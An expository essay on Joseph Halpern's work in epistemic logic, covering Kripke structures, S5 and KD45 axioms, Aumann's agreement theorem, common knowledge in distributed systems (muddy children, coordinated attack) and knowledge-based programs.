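# Joseph Halpern on knowledge, belief and plausibility, and what his work offers to machine reasoning under uncertainty

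## Knowledge as truth in every possible world

Joseph Halpern (1953–2026) was an Israeli-American computer scientist who built mathematical models of knowledge, belief and uncertainty. He headed the mathematics department of a secondary school in Ghana for two years before earning a doctorate in mathematics at Harvard in 1981. He then worked at the IBM Almaden Research Center in San Jose, California, and in 1996 moved to Cornell University for the rest of his career. According to The Cornell Daily Sun's *A Renaissance Man* (2026), he once introduced himself to an audience of Princeton economists as a mathematics PhD who called himself a computer scientist and had come to talk about a subject studied mainly by philosophers. In 1986 he founded the conferences on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK), where people from all those fields still meet. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge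 in a Distributed Environment*, which he wrote with Yoram Moses, won the 1997 Gödel Prize and the 2009 Dijkstra Prize, according to the Computational Complexity blog's obituary, *Joe Halpern (1953-2026)* (2026). He died of cancer in Ithaca, New York, on 13 February 2026.

Epistemic logic is the formal study of knowledge and belief. The philosophers who founded it mostly asked which principles govern a single person's knowledge. Halpern and his co-authors asked more practical questions. In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) ask what a robot needs to know to open a safe, and when a database should answer "I don't know". They are mainly interested in groups, because a negotiator or a process in a computer network has to take account of what the others know. An "agent" in this literature is anything to which it is useful to ascribe information, usually a person,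 a robot or a program, though it can be a wire in a circuit.

### Hintikka and Aumann

The central idea came from philosophy. Georg Henrik von Wright began the modern formal study of knowledge in 1951. In 1962 Jaakko Hintikka published *Knowledge and Belief*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) treats as the foundational text. Hintikka proposed that an attitude such as knowing or believing divides the possible worlds, each a complete way things might be, into those that fit the attitude and those that do not. An agent's uncertainty is the set of worlds she cannot rule out, and she knows a statement when it is true in all of them.

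Someone walking through San Francisco in sunshine, with no news from London, thinks it could be raining or sunny in London, so she considers both kinds of world possible. San Francisco is sunny in all of these worlds, so she knows the weather there but not in London. If a reliable friend phones to say that London is sunny, she can discard the worlds where it is raining there, and she knows more because fewer worlds remain.

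In these models, a possible world specifies only the facts that the modeller has chosen to include. In a model of poker, for example, a world is a deal of the cards. The term "possible world" sounds grander than this, and Hintikka preferred "scenarios". He called the usual term "a symptom of intellectual megalomania" in a 2003 remark, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology* reproduces.

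Economics had its own version. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) represented a person's information as a partition, a division of all the states of the world into cells that do not overlap. The person learns only which cell contains the true state. An event is a set of states, and the person knows an event exactly when that whole cell lies inside it. Aumann used sets rather than logical formulas, and this remains the usual style in game theory.

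### Kripke structures

Several logicians developed the mathematics of possible worlds in the 1950s, and Saul Kripke gave it its present form in 1963. A Kripke structure M for n agents consists of:

- a set S of possible worlds;
- an interpretation π, which fixes for each world which basic statements (p, q and so on) are true there;
- for each agent i, a possibility relation R_i, which is a set of pairs of worlds. The pair (s, t) belongs to R_i when agent i, in world s, considers world t possible.

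The language has the basic statements, "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (⇒), and an operator K_i for each agent. K_i φ reads "agent i knows φ". Its truth condition is the definition on which nearly everything later depends:

K_i φ is true at world s if and only if φ is true at every world t such that (s, t) is in R_i.

Since φ may itself contain knowledge operators, the same clause covers knowledge about knowledge, to any depth.

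Suppose a coin lies heads up under a cup. Alice has looked under the cup. Bob watched her look but has not seen the coin. Two worlds are enough to model this situation. The coin shows heads in world H and tails in world T. Let p stand for "the coin shows heads". Alice can tell the two worlds apart, so R_Alice contains only (H, H) and (T, T). Bob cannot, so R_Bob contains all four pairs.

At H, the only world Alice considers possible is H itself, and p is true there, so K_Alice p holds. Bob considers T possible as well, and p is false at T, so K_Bob p fails. Now take the statement "Alice knows which side is up", or K_Alice p ∨ K_Alice ¬p. It is true at H, where Alice knows p, and it is true at T, where she knows ¬p. Those are all the worlds Bob considers possible. So at H we have

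¬K_Bob p ∧ K_Bob(K_Alice p ∨ K_Alice ¬p).

Bob does not know the outcome, but he knows that Alice knows it. He does not know that Alice knows the coin shows heads, because he considers T possible, and at T she does not know this.

This small model implicitly assumes that Alice knows Bob is ignorant, since he is ignorant in the one world she considers possible. Suppose instead that Alice left the room for a minute and cannot tell whether Bob peeked. A world must now record both the side of the coin and whether Bob peeked, which makes four worlds. If the coin shows heads and Bob has not peeked, he is as ignorant as before. But Alice now considers two worlds possible, and in one of them Bob has peeked and knows p, so she no longer knows that he is ignorant. The coin shows heads in both worlds, which differ only in what Bob knows. Fagin and colleagues use a three-world example about the weather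 to make the same point, that the basic facts alone do not identify a world because the possibility relations matter too.

A structure may also need worlds that an agent has already excluded. In an example from Fagin and colleagues, two players each receive one card from a deck of three, A, B and C, and the third card stays face down. In the world (A, B), player 1 holds A and player 2 holds B. Player 1 can rule out (B, C) there because he sees his own A. But he considers (A, C) possible, and in (A, C) player 2 would consider (B, C) possible. Without (B, C), the model would misrepresent what player 1 knows about player 2.

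### The S5 axioms

In both examples an agent considers t possible from s exactly when she has the same information in s and in t. This is an equivalence relation. Every world is possible from itself (reflexive), if t is possible from s then s is possible from t (symmetric), and if t is possible from s and u is possible from t then u is possible from s (transitive). An equivalence relation divides the worlds into the cells of a partition, and Fagin and colleagues use this fact to translate between Kripke's structures and Aumann's. The two are the same model except for the interpretation π, which Aumann did not need.

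Equivalence relations give knowledge the properties that logicians call S5. The table lists these properties with their traditional one-character labels, along with axiom D, which matters for belief.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words | Condition on R_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution (K) | (K_i φ ∧ K_i(φ ⇒ ψ)) ⇒ K_i ψ | An agent who knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, knows ψ | None |
| Knowledge (T) | K_i φ ⇒ φ | What an agent knows is true | Reflexive |
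| Positive introspection (4) | K_i φ ⇒ K_i K_i φ | An agent who knows φ knows that she knows it | Transitive |
| Negative introspection (5) | ¬K_i φ ⇒ K_i ¬K_i φ | An agent who does not know φ knows that she does not | Euclidean: if t and u are both possible from s, then u is possible from t |
| Consistency (D) | ¬K_i false | An agent does not know (or believe) a contradiction | Serial: from every world, at least one world is possible |

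S5 consists of K, T, 4 and 5, the ordinary laws of propositional logic, and a rule of generalization that lets us infer K_i φ from a proof of φ. The rule does not let us infer that agent i knows φ just because φ is true, an inference that fails for Bob and his coin.

Each axiom follows from a condition on R_i. Axiom T follows from reflexivity: the agent considers the actual world possible, so whatever holds in all the worlds she considers possible is true. For axiom 4, suppose she knows φ at s. By transitivity, she can reach in one step any world she can reach in two, so φ is true there, and she therefore knows φ at each world possible from s. For axiom 5, suppose she does not know φ at s. Then φ is false at some world u that is possible from s. By the Euclidean condition, u is also possible from every world t that is possible from s, so she does not know φ at any such t, and at s she knows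 that she does not know it. A reflexive and Euclidean relation is also symmetric and transitive, so axiom 4 is redundant in S5.

Distribution and generalization hold for every choice of relation. Together they imply that agents know every logical consequence of what they know, an unrealistic property called logical omniscience.

Philosophers have mostly criticized negative introspection. Fagin and colleagues describe a father, Fred, who refuses to consider it possible that his son Harry takes drugs. If Harry does take them, Fred does not know that Harry is drug-free, because it is false. But Fred would hardly admit that he does not know it, so axiom 5 looks wrong for him. Dropping that axiom and keeping the others leaves a weaker system, S4, whose relations are reflexive and transitive. Fagin and colleagues reply that there is no one "true" notion of knowledge and that the right axioms depend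 on the application. This seems fair as far as it goes. S5 is hard to fault where "agent i knows φ" means only that φ follows from the information i has, as with cards or the memory of a computer process, but it describes people like Fred much less well.

### From knowledge to belief

Fred's state of mind is better described as belief. Because beliefs can be false, the standard system for belief, KD45, replaces the knowledge axiom T with the weaker consistency axiom D. It keeps both introspection axioms and the same truth condition, with B_i ("agent i believes") in place of K_i. The relation must now be serial, transitive and Euclidean, but need not be reflexive.

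Suppose Bob is sure, wrongly, that the coin has two heads. At both H and T, he considers only H possible. At T, he therefore believes p although p is false. The actual world is not in the set he considers possible, which S5 does not allow. He still considers one world possible, so he does not believe a contradiction, and he knows what he believes. He also believes that his beliefs about the coin are correct, since at H they are.

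*A Guide to Completeness and Complexity for Modal Logics of Knowledge* (Halpern and Moses, 1992) is the standard reference on whether a list of valid principles is complete. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I*, cite it for the theorem that S5 is sound and complete for structures with equivalence relations, and KD45 for structures with serial, transitive and Euclidean ones. Soundness means that every provable formula is true at every world of every such structure, and completeness means that every formula true at all those worlds is provable.

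The completeness proof builds a single structure out of formulas. It has a world for each maximal consistent set of formulas, meaning a consistent set to which one can add no other formula without contradiction. World W is possible for agent i from world V when W contains every φ for which V contains K_i φ. One then shows that a formula is true at a world exactly when it belongs to the set that defines that world. Any formula the axioms do not refute belongs to some such set, so it is true at some world. Hence a formula that is true at every world must be provable.

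Halpern and Moses also determined how hard it is to decide whether some structure makes a given formula true at some world. For S5 with one agent the problem is NP-complete, as it is for ordinary propositional logic. With several agents it becomes PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists generally think such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. The classification changes because a single set of worlds, all possible from one another, is always enough for one agent, but with two agents, what Alice thinks Bob thinks Alice thinks can differ at every level. Adding an operator for common knowledge (everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end) raises the difficulty again, to that of the hardest problems solvable in exponential time.

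### Probability

A possibility relation can represent that Bob considers tails possible, but not how likely he thinks it is. Representing likelihood requires a probability space, which consists of a set W of worlds, a collection F of subsets of W closed under union and complement, and a function Pr that assigns each set in F a number between 0 and 1. Pr must assign 0 to the empty set and 1 to W, and the probability of the union of two disjoint sets must be the sum of their probabilities.

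Aumann's model already had both ingredients. He supposed that two people start from the same probabilities (a common prior) and that each then conditions on a cell of their own partition, which means discarding the states outside the cell and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. His theorem is that if their resulting probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal, even if the two people have different information. In the proof, common knowledge guarantees a set P of states that is made up of whole cells of person 1's partition and also of whole cells of person 2's. Throughout P, person 1's probability for the event is a fixed number q₁ and person 2's is a fixed number q₂. Averaging over person 1's cells shows that the event has probability q₁ given P. Averaging over person 2's cells gives q₂, so the two numbers are the same.

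Two people can know each other's probability for an event and still disagree. Aumann's counterexample has four equally likely states, a, b, c and d. Person 1 has the cells {a, b} and {c, d}, person 2 has {a, b, c} and {d}, the event is {a, d}, and the true state is a. Person 1 gives the event probability 1/2 and person 2 gives it 1/3. Person 1 knows that person 2's number is 1/3, because it is 1/3 at both a and b. Person 2 knows that person 1's number is 1/2, because it is 1/2 in every state. But person 2 cannot rule out state c, and at c person 1 could not rule out d, where person 2 would be certain of the event. So person 2 does not know that person 1 knows person 2's number, and that one missing level of knowledge is enough to make disagreement possible.

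## 1984 to 1990: knowledge and common knowledge in distributed systems

Aumann's counterexample depended on a single missing level of knowledge. Computers in a network usually supply a missing level by sending another message, which may arrive late or never. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, first presented at a conference in 1984, Halpern and Moses (1990) asked how far messages can raise a group's level of knowledge and which joint actions each level makes possible.

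A distributed system is a collection of processors that communicate over a network. Its designers specify what the whole system should do, but each processor can act only on its own information. So designers already talked informally about knowledge, arguing, for example, that a sender that receives an acknowledgement knows its packet has arrived and can safely delete it. But their formal proofs left knowledge out. Halpern and Moses thought this made the proofs unintuitive and hard to follow, and they wanted a definition of knowledge precise enough to use in them.

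### Runs, points and local states

Their definition adapts the possible-worlds model to things that change over time. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *Common knowledge revisited*, give a compact version:

- At each moment every agent i has a local state, which contains all the information it has. The environment also has a state, which covers everything else that matters, such as messages in transit.
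- A global state is a list (s_e, s_1, …, s_n) of the environment's state and the n local states.
- A run is a function from the times 0, 1, 2, … to global states. It is one complete history.
- A system is a set of runs, namely all those that could occur.

A point (r, m) is the run r at time m. Points serve as the possible worlds, and an agent considers possible every point that fits its local state:

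K_i φ is true at (r, m) if and only if φ is true at every point of the system where agent i has the same local state as at (r, m).

Suppose a sender transmits one packet, the receiver acknowledges it, and the network may lose either message. There are three kinds of run: the packet is lost, the packet arrives but the acknowledgement is lost, or both arrive. Until the sender receives an acknowledgement, its local state is compatible with all three, so it does not know that the packet has arrived. Its local state includes an acknowledgement only in the third kind of run, after the packet has arrived, so the sender then knows that the packet has arrived. If the system also contained runs in which the network forged acknowledgements, the sender would not know this even with an acknowledgement in its local state. An agent's knowledge therefore depends on the set of runs as well as on its own state.

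Having the same local state is an equivalence relation, so knowledge in this sense satisfies the S5 axioms. The modeller ascribes this knowledge to the processor, which need not compute φ, report it or represent it. Even a component whose state never changes "knows" every fact that is true at all points of the system.

This definition suits the designer's purpose, though it would be a strange account of human knowledge. If the sender's information leaves open whether the packet has arrived, no program can make it safe to delete the packet. The definition is less useful for showing what a processor can do. A processor that stores a large number "knows" the number's prime factors, since they are the same at every point, but it may have no practical way of finding them. Halpern and Moses suggested that, for some applications, a processor should count as knowing only what appears explicitly in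 its database.

The modeller also has to decide what a local state contains. If it contains everything the processor has sent and received, the processor never forgets, and it knows at least as much about the basic facts as under any other choice. Impossibility proofs therefore use complete histories. If it contains only the current memory, the processor can forget. Halpern (2018), in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, argues that having to make this choice is an advantage over the usual practice in game theory, where the modeller draws an ellipse around the positions that a player cannot tell apart. In one well-known puzzle, a player forgets an early chance move but may switch strategies halfway through. If she remembers having switched, she can work out the move she was supposed to have forgotten. Writing down the player's local state resolves the puzzle, because the modeller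 must decide whether that state includes her current strategy.

### From distributed to common knowledge

There are several things one might mean by saying that a group G knows φ. Halpern and Moses arranged them from weakest to strongest:

- Distributed knowledge, D φ: someone who had all the members' knowledge together would know φ. Formally, φ is true at every point where all the members have the same local states as they have now.
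- Someone knows, S φ: at least one member knows φ.
- Everyone knows, E φ: every member knows φ. E² φ means that everyone knows E φ, E³ φ that everyone knows E² φ, and so on.
- Common knowledge, C φ: E^k φ is true for every k.

If the processors share one memory and know only what it contains, these levels of knowledge all coincide. If each has its own memory, the levels all differ, and different tasks call for different ones. A deadlock, in which several programs wait for one another, is typically only distributed knowledge at first, and a detection algorithm must ensure that some processor knows of it. Someone introducing a new communication convention wants to make it common knowledge.

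We can picture the higher levels by linking two points whenever some member of the group has the same local state at both. Then E φ is true at a point if φ is true at every point one link away, and E^k φ is true if φ is true at every point k links away. C φ is true if φ is true at every point that any chain of links can reach, so one point where φ is false rules out common knowledge, even at the end of a very long chain.

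A group can have distributed knowledge of a statement that its members would not all know even if they talked to each other. *Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge* (Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois, 2026) considers a case where p is true, Anne does not know it, and Bill knows both of these things. Anne and Bill then have distributed knowledge that "p is true and Anne does not know it". Once Bill tells Anne, the statement is false, so they can never both know it. If Anne and Bill share what they know and Cath cannot tell that they have, she must still consider it possible that they have not, and they must take her uncertainty into account. Balbiani and colleagues developed a logic for this situation.

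### The muddy children

Some children in a group have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows if her own forehead is muddy. The children reason perfectly, tell the truth and answer at the same time. If k of them are muddy, everyone answers no to the first k−1 questions, and the muddy children answer yes to the kth.

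Let m be the statement that at least one child is muddy. If two or more are muddy, every child can see that m is true before the father announces it, so it is not obvious what they learn from him. Take three children, Alice, Bob and Carol, and describe each world by listing the muddy ones. A child cannot distinguish two worlds that differ only in whether that child is muddy.

Suppose first that Alice and Bob are muddy. Everyone can see mud, so E m is true. But Alice considers it possible that only Bob is muddy, and in that world Bob would see two clean faces and consider it possible that nobody is muddy. So Alice does not know that Bob knows m, and E² m is false. The father's announcement rules out the world where nobody is muddy. If Bob were the only muddy child, he would now say yes to the first question. He says no, so Alice knows that she is muddy too. Bob reasons the same way about Alice,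 and both say yes to the second question. Carol then knows that she is clean, because otherwise they would still have been unsure.

Now suppose all three are muddy. Each child sees two muddy faces, so she knows that each of the others sees at least one, and E² m is true. E³ m is false, because Alice considers it possible that only Bob and Carol are muddy. In that world, Bob would consider it possible that only Carol is muddy, and in that world, Carol would consider it possible that nobody is, which would make m false. The announcement rules out the world where nobody is muddy. The first round of noes rules out the worlds with one muddy child, and the second rules out those with two. At the third question, all three say yes.

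When k children are muddy, the world without mud is k links away, so before the father speaks, E^(k−1) m is true and E^k m is false. His announcement makes m common knowledge among the children, though Halpern and Moses point out that E^k m would be enough for them to work out the answer.

Without the announcement, the children would never find out whether they are muddy. In every world, each child would consider it possible that she is muddy and possible that she is clean, so every child would answer no. Since they would give the same answers in every world, those answers would rule out no worlds, and the children would learn nothing from being asked again. If two or more children are muddy, it would not help for the father to tell each child m without the others noticing, because each already knows it. Researchers have recently also used the puzzle to test language models.

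### The coordinated attack

The children need only finitely many levels of knowledge, but Jim Gray's coordinated attack problem, from 1978, requires infinitely many. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. If they attack together they win, and if only one attacks he loses. They start without a plan, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who takes an hour for each trip and might be captured. Tonight he gets through every time. How long do the generals need to arrange an attack?

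The generals can never coordinate their attack. Suppose General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn" and it arrives. B now knows what A wants, but A does not know that B knows. B sends an acknowledgement, and when it arrives A knows that B knows, but B does not know that it has arrived. Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge, but the next level is still missing. Yemini and Cohen had already proved in 1979 that no number of acknowledgements is enough. Halpern and Moses explained why with two results.

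In any correct protocol, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Let ψ be "both generals are attacking", and take any point where ψ is true. Each general follows a fixed protocol, so what he does depends only on his own history. At every point that A considers possible, he has the same history and therefore attacks. The protocol never lets one general attack alone, so B attacks at all of these points too. Hence A knows ψ, and by the same argument so does B. So ψ implies E ψ ("everyone knows ψ") at every point of the system. Since everyone knows ψ, everyone therefore also knows E ψ, and likewise E² ψ and every further level.

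The other result is that unreliable messages cannot create common knowledge. Suppose that messages may always fail to arrive, and that a general who hears nothing cannot tell whether his own messages got through. Then every run has a corresponding silent run, with the same starting conditions and clock readings, in which no message arrives. At any given time, exactly the same facts are common knowledge in both runs.

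The proof relies on the fact that when φ is common knowledge, each general knows that it is. So if A has the same history at two points, φ is common knowledge at both or at neither, and the same holds for B. If B received the last message delivered, A cannot tell that it arrived. There is therefore another run where that message did not arrive but A's history is the same, so φ is common knowledge in both runs or in neither. The second run has at least one fewer delivered message. Repeating this step removes all the messages and leaves the silent run.

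In the silent run the generals do not attack, because they started without a plan. So the attack is not common knowledge in that run, and therefore not in any other. Since the generals cannot attack without common knowledge, they never attack under any correct protocol.

Facts can still become common knowledge without messages. If both generals can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five. If enough messages arrive, the generals can reach E^k (k levels of "everyone knows that") for any finite k, but they still cannot coordinate their attack without common knowledge.

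### Uncertain timing

Guaranteed delivery does not solve the problem either if the delivery time can vary. Halpern and Moses imagine two processors, R2 and D2. A message from R2 reaches D2 either immediately or exactly ε seconds later, and both know this. R2 sends a message at time t without saying what time it is. R2 cannot be sure that D2 has received it until t + ε. D2 cannot tell whether the message was delayed, so it must wait ε seconds after receiving it to know that R2 is sure. Since the message may have arrived as late as t + ε, R2 must wait until t + 2ε to know that D2 knows this. Every further level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another ε seconds, so the processors never reach common knowledge that the message was delivered, even if ε is a nanosecond.

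If the delay were always exactly ε, the sending of the message would be common knowledge at t + ε. The same is true if the two share a clock and R2 includes the time in the message. These cases differ from the original because the two can change state at the same instant. When a fact becomes common knowledge, everyone in the group must come to know this at once, so all their local states have to change together. Real systems always have slight uncertainty about clocks and delivery times, and Halpern and Moses proved that under such uncertainty nothing can become common knowledge unless it was common knowledge at the start. Strictly speaking, this applies even to the muddy children, because they do not all hear and understand their father at exactly the same moment.

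Common knowledge remains unattainable for the same reasons even when it is a finite condition, so its infinite definition is not the cause. Fagin and colleagues cite a theorem of Fischer and Immerman that if every agent has only finitely many possible local states, common knowledge is equivalent to E^k for some large enough k.

### How agents coordinate anyway

People make agreements, and databases in different places record the same transactions, so either they do not need common knowledge or they have something close enough to it.

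One reply is that whether the children attain common knowledge depends on how finely we model time. If the unit is a minute, all the children hear their father in the same unit, so they attain it. Fagin and colleagues propose testing a coarse model like this by checking that the behaviour we care about also occurs in a finer one. Suppose each child takes between 8 and 10 milliseconds to process what she hears, and always gives her own answer before hearing the others'. The children still say yes exactly when they know whether they are muddy, so the coarse model is adequate for this purpose. It would not be adequate if we also required them to answer at exactly the same time.

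Common knowledge is a practical tool for the many algorithms that run in rounds. Halpern describes the problem of getting processes to reach the same decision simultaneously when up to t of them may crash. Dwork and Moses showed that common knowledge among the processes that have not failed is necessary and sufficient for this. A surprising consequence is that agreement takes longest when no process crashes. The processes then need t + 1 rounds, because each has to allow for failures that others may have seen. If t processes crash in the first round without sending anything, the rest know exactly which have failed and can finish one round later.

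Another reply is that most tasks do not require perfect simultaneity. Halpern and Moses defined weaker states of knowledge to match weaker forms of coordination. They started from a different characterisation of common knowledge, as the weakest condition X that satisfies

X ≡ E(φ ∧ X).

In words, everyone knows φ and knows that this very condition holds. This seems closer to what happens when the father speaks, since the children do not learn infinitely many facts one at a time. Replacing E with something weaker gives the variants.

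| State of knowledge | What replaces "everyone knows" | Matching coordination | Conditions under which messages can produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | (nothing) | All act at the same instant | A known exact delay, or a shared clock and a limit on delays |
| ε-common knowledge | Each knows at some time within an interval of length ε | All act within ε of each other | Delivery to everyone within ε of each other |
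| Eventual common knowledge | Each knows at some time in the run | If one acts, all do sooner or later | Guaranteed delivery, with no limit on delays |
| Timestamped common knowledge | Each knows when its own clock reads T | All act at T on their own clocks | Limits on delays and on differences between clocks |

If the messenger is certain to arrive within ε, General A can send the order and attack at once, and B can attack when he receives it, so their attacks are at most ε apart. If the messenger is certain to arrive but might take any length of time, the same plan guarantees that both attack eventually. If he may never arrive, no protocol can guarantee even an eventual attack by both. Timestamped common knowledge is full common knowledge at time T if the clocks are identical, and it implies ε-common knowledge if they differ by at most ε. Halpern and Moses thought it the most natural notion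 for protocols that work in phases, where "the end of phase 2" serves as the clock reading.

Agents can also act as if they had common knowledge. R2 might treat the message as common knowledge on sending it, and D2 on receiving it. R2 is then wrong for up to ε seconds. Similarly, when sites in a distributed database record a transaction at slightly different times, their records briefly disagree.

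Halpern and Moses call such an assumption internally knowledge consistent if no agent can ever discover that it is false. More exactly, all the ascribed beliefs must be true in some subset of the runs, and every local history that can occur in the full system must also occur in that subset. For the muddy children, the subset consists of the runs in which they all hear their father at the same instant. This explains why the usual analysis of the puzzle is harmless. Acting on such an assumption can still be unsafe, because a false belief can harm an agent who never discovers that it is false.

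Beliefs, unlike knowledge, can be false, and common belief obeys different laws from common knowledge. Suppose Alice thinks it is common belief between her and Bob that they are meeting at noon, while Bob thinks they are meeting at one. The noon meeting is not common belief, but because Alice believes it is, the two do not commonly believe that it isn't. Negative introspection therefore fails for the pair, even if it holds for each of them separately. Positive introspection and consistency still hold. It is also common belief that whatever is commonly believed is true, which is a weaker form of axiom T.

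### Attacking without certainty

A decision theorist might object that only the generals' insistence on certainty keeps them from attacking. Suppose an attack makes sense on just a few nights, and only A can tell which. On those nights a joint attack is worth 1 to each general, a lone attack is worth −10 to each, and staying put is worth 0. The messenger gets through 99% of the time. On such a night, A plans to send one message and then attack, and B plans to attack if he receives it. A's expected payoff is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89, which is better than staying put. B does well to attack if the message comes and to stay put if it does not, since silence usually means that conditions are bad, so neither general has a reason to change his plan.

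The generals can have a probabilistic counterpart of common knowledge, often called common p-belief, which means that everyone believes φ with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. Whenever the message has arrived, B is certain that it has and A is 99% sure, so both believe it with probability at least 0.99. The induction used for the attack then shows that a single delivery is enough to make the message's arrival common 0.99-belief. Halpern and Moses remarked that, given suitable assumptions about delivery, it is easy to find a protocol that makes a joint attack very likely.

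The objection is right about what rational generals should do, and it shows that the impossibility theorem is easy to read too much into. The theorem still holds, because it is about guaranteed success. Halpern also had a practical reason for leaving probabilities out. Messages in real networks often disappear because of congestion, and the probability of congestion is extremely hard to estimate.

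Levels of knowledge still matter when probabilities are taken into account. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that automatic confirmations can ruin a plan that would work without them. Suppose every message in the example triggers a confirmation, every confirmation triggers another, and each has a 1% chance of getting lost. If A receives no confirmation, either his message was lost, which has probability 1%, or the reply was, which has probability 0.99%. B is therefore slightly more likely than not to have heard nothing and to stay put, so A should stay put too. If B receives the message but hears nothing after confirming it, A probably never got the confirmation and is staying put, so B should do the same. This reasoning extends to any number of confirmations, provided each general expects the other to follow it at every step. Generals who treated five or more confirmations as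 enough, and expected the same of each other, could still attack.

The generals can also limit their risk without knowing how often messages get lost, by introducing randomness. In Varghese and Lynch's version of the problem, there are R rounds of messages, and an adversary decides in advance which ones to destroy. One general secretly rolls an R-sided die and attaches the result, the key, to his messages. Each general keeps track of an information level, which starts at 0, rises to 1 when he has heard what everyone initially wants, and rises to n + 1 when he learns that all the others have reached n. At the end he attacks if everyone wanted to and his level is at least as high as the key. Final levels never differ by more than one, so the generals disagree only if the key equals the higher of two adjacent levels, which has probability at most 1/R.

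Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) proved in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* that these levels correspond exactly to levels of knowledge. If φ describes what everyone initially wants, a general is at level n when he knows E^(n−1) φ but does not know E^n φ. In effect, the algorithm randomly picks how many levels of knowledge the generals will require.

Lehnherr and Rajsbaum also proved that no protocol with R rounds of messages can guarantee a chance of disagreement below 1/R, improving on the previous lower bound of 1/(R + 1). Their proof uses a chain of possible executions that runs from one where no message arrives to one where they all do. Neighbouring executions look the same to one of the generals, so he attacks with the same probability in both. Over the whole chain, the probability of attack has to rise from 0 to 1. It can rise in only R steps, and no step can be larger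 than the chance of disagreement, so that chance must be at least 1/R. Without any assumption about the messenger, the generals therefore need 100 rounds of messages to bring the risk down to 1%.

### How people recognise common knowledge

People cannot hold infinitely many levels of knowledge in mind, and even three or four are hard to follow. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) propose that people track a few levels explicitly and otherwise rely on a sense that an event is public. In their first study, 60 participants read short stories in which two characters, Edward and Sally, learned of an event such as a car crash. In the public condition, they witnessed it together. In the asymmetrical condition, one of them knew that the other knew, but not the reverse. In the reciprocal condition, each knew that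 the other knew, but this was not out in the open. Participants then rated how certain they were that Edward had various thoughts about Sally's knowledge, with up to six levels of embedding.

For public events, average certainty was 87.7% for the event itself, and 76.2%, 74.1% and 72.5% for two, four and six levels. Certainty fell only slightly after the second level, as one would expect if people infer the deeper levels from the event being public. In the other conditions, ratings for deep levels were much lower but still well above zero, although they should have been zero.

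De Freitas and colleagues also presented a thought with 18 levels, too many for anyone to be expected to follow. Participants sided with one of three commentators. One said such a thought was justified however many levels it had, another said it was not, and the third said there was no way to tell. For public events, 63.3% chose "justified", against 23.3% in the asymmetrical condition. A second study, with 57 participants, used animated videos of two security guards who see someone spill coffee in a library. When the guards saw the spill in full view of each other, 89.5% chose "justified", compared with 17.5% when each saw it without seeing the other.

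These results fit the fixed-point description of common knowledge better than the infinite list. They also show that people sometimes see common knowledge where there is none, as Alice did about her meeting with Bob. The samples were small, and the participants judged fictional characters and had nothing at stake. Earlier experiments that De Freitas and colleagues describe looked at choices. Participants imagined themselves as hunters who could go after large game together or small game alone. They were more likely to choose the joint hunt when a public smoke signal announced the large game than when the news came through a series of private messages.

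## 1985 to 1997: programs that act on what they know

The generals can attack together only if they have common knowledge that they are attacking. From a result like this, a designer learns what agents must know before they act. From 1985, Halpern and Ronald Fagin, a colleague at IBM, studied protocols that make such conditions part of the agents' instructions. In their 1995 book, Fagin and colleagues call these instructions knowledge-based programs. Each line has the form

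if t ∧ k do a.

Here t is a standard test, which the agent can settle from its own local state, k is a knowledge test such as K_i φ or ¬K_i φ, and a is an action. The program for a muddy child has two lines. If she has heard the father's question and knows whether she is muddy, she says yes. If she has heard it and does not know, she says no.

### Sending one bit

A sender S has to get one bit, a 0 or a 1, to a receiver R. The channel may lose messages but does not alter them. In the obvious ordinary program, S keeps sending the bit until it receives an acknowledgement, and R keeps sending acknowledgements once it has the bit. The knowledge-based version replaces these triggers with the reasons behind them. If K_R(bit) stands for "R knows the value of the bit", the program is:

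- S: if ¬K_S K_R(bit), send the bit.
- R: if K_R(bit) ∧ ¬K_R K_S K_R(bit), send an acknowledgement.

*Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)* (Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus, 2023) works out which states this program can reach. In its model, S sees the bit and whether an acknowledgement has arrived, while R sees only what it has received.

1. At the start R has received nothing and considers both values possible, so it does not acknowledge. S sends the bit.
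2. Suppose the bit is 0 and it gets through. R now knows that the bit is 0 and starts to acknowledge. Nothing has changed in S's local state, so S does not know that R knows, and it keeps sending.
3. Suppose an acknowledgement gets through. R acknowledges only when it knows the bit, so S now knows that R knows it, and stops.
4. Nothing has changed in R's local state. R never learns that S knows, so it goes on acknowledging for ever.

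On this channel the agents behave as they would under the ordinary program. On other channels they send fewer messages. If every message arrives in the round it is sent, S sends the bit once and R sends nothing. If the bit's value is common knowledge from the start, neither sends anything, though under the ordinary program S would still send the bit.

### Implementations as fixed points

Step 3 relied on the fact that R's program never has R acknowledge a bit it does not know. An agent's knowledge always depends on which runs are possible, and under a knowledge-based program, which runs are possible also depends on what the agents know. A processor cannot tell from its local state alone whether a knowledge test holds, so it cannot run such a program directly. The program is a specification, and someone still has to find an ordinary protocol that meets it.

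In *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications*, Halpern gives a small example. An agent can see a variable y, which starts at 0, but cannot see a variable x, which never changes. Its program repeats the instruction "if you know that x = 0, add 1 to y" forever. If x could have started at any natural number, the agent never knows that x = 0, and y stays at 0. If x can only have started at 0, the agent always knows that x = 0, and y grows at every step. The agent starts in the same local state in both cases but acts differently.

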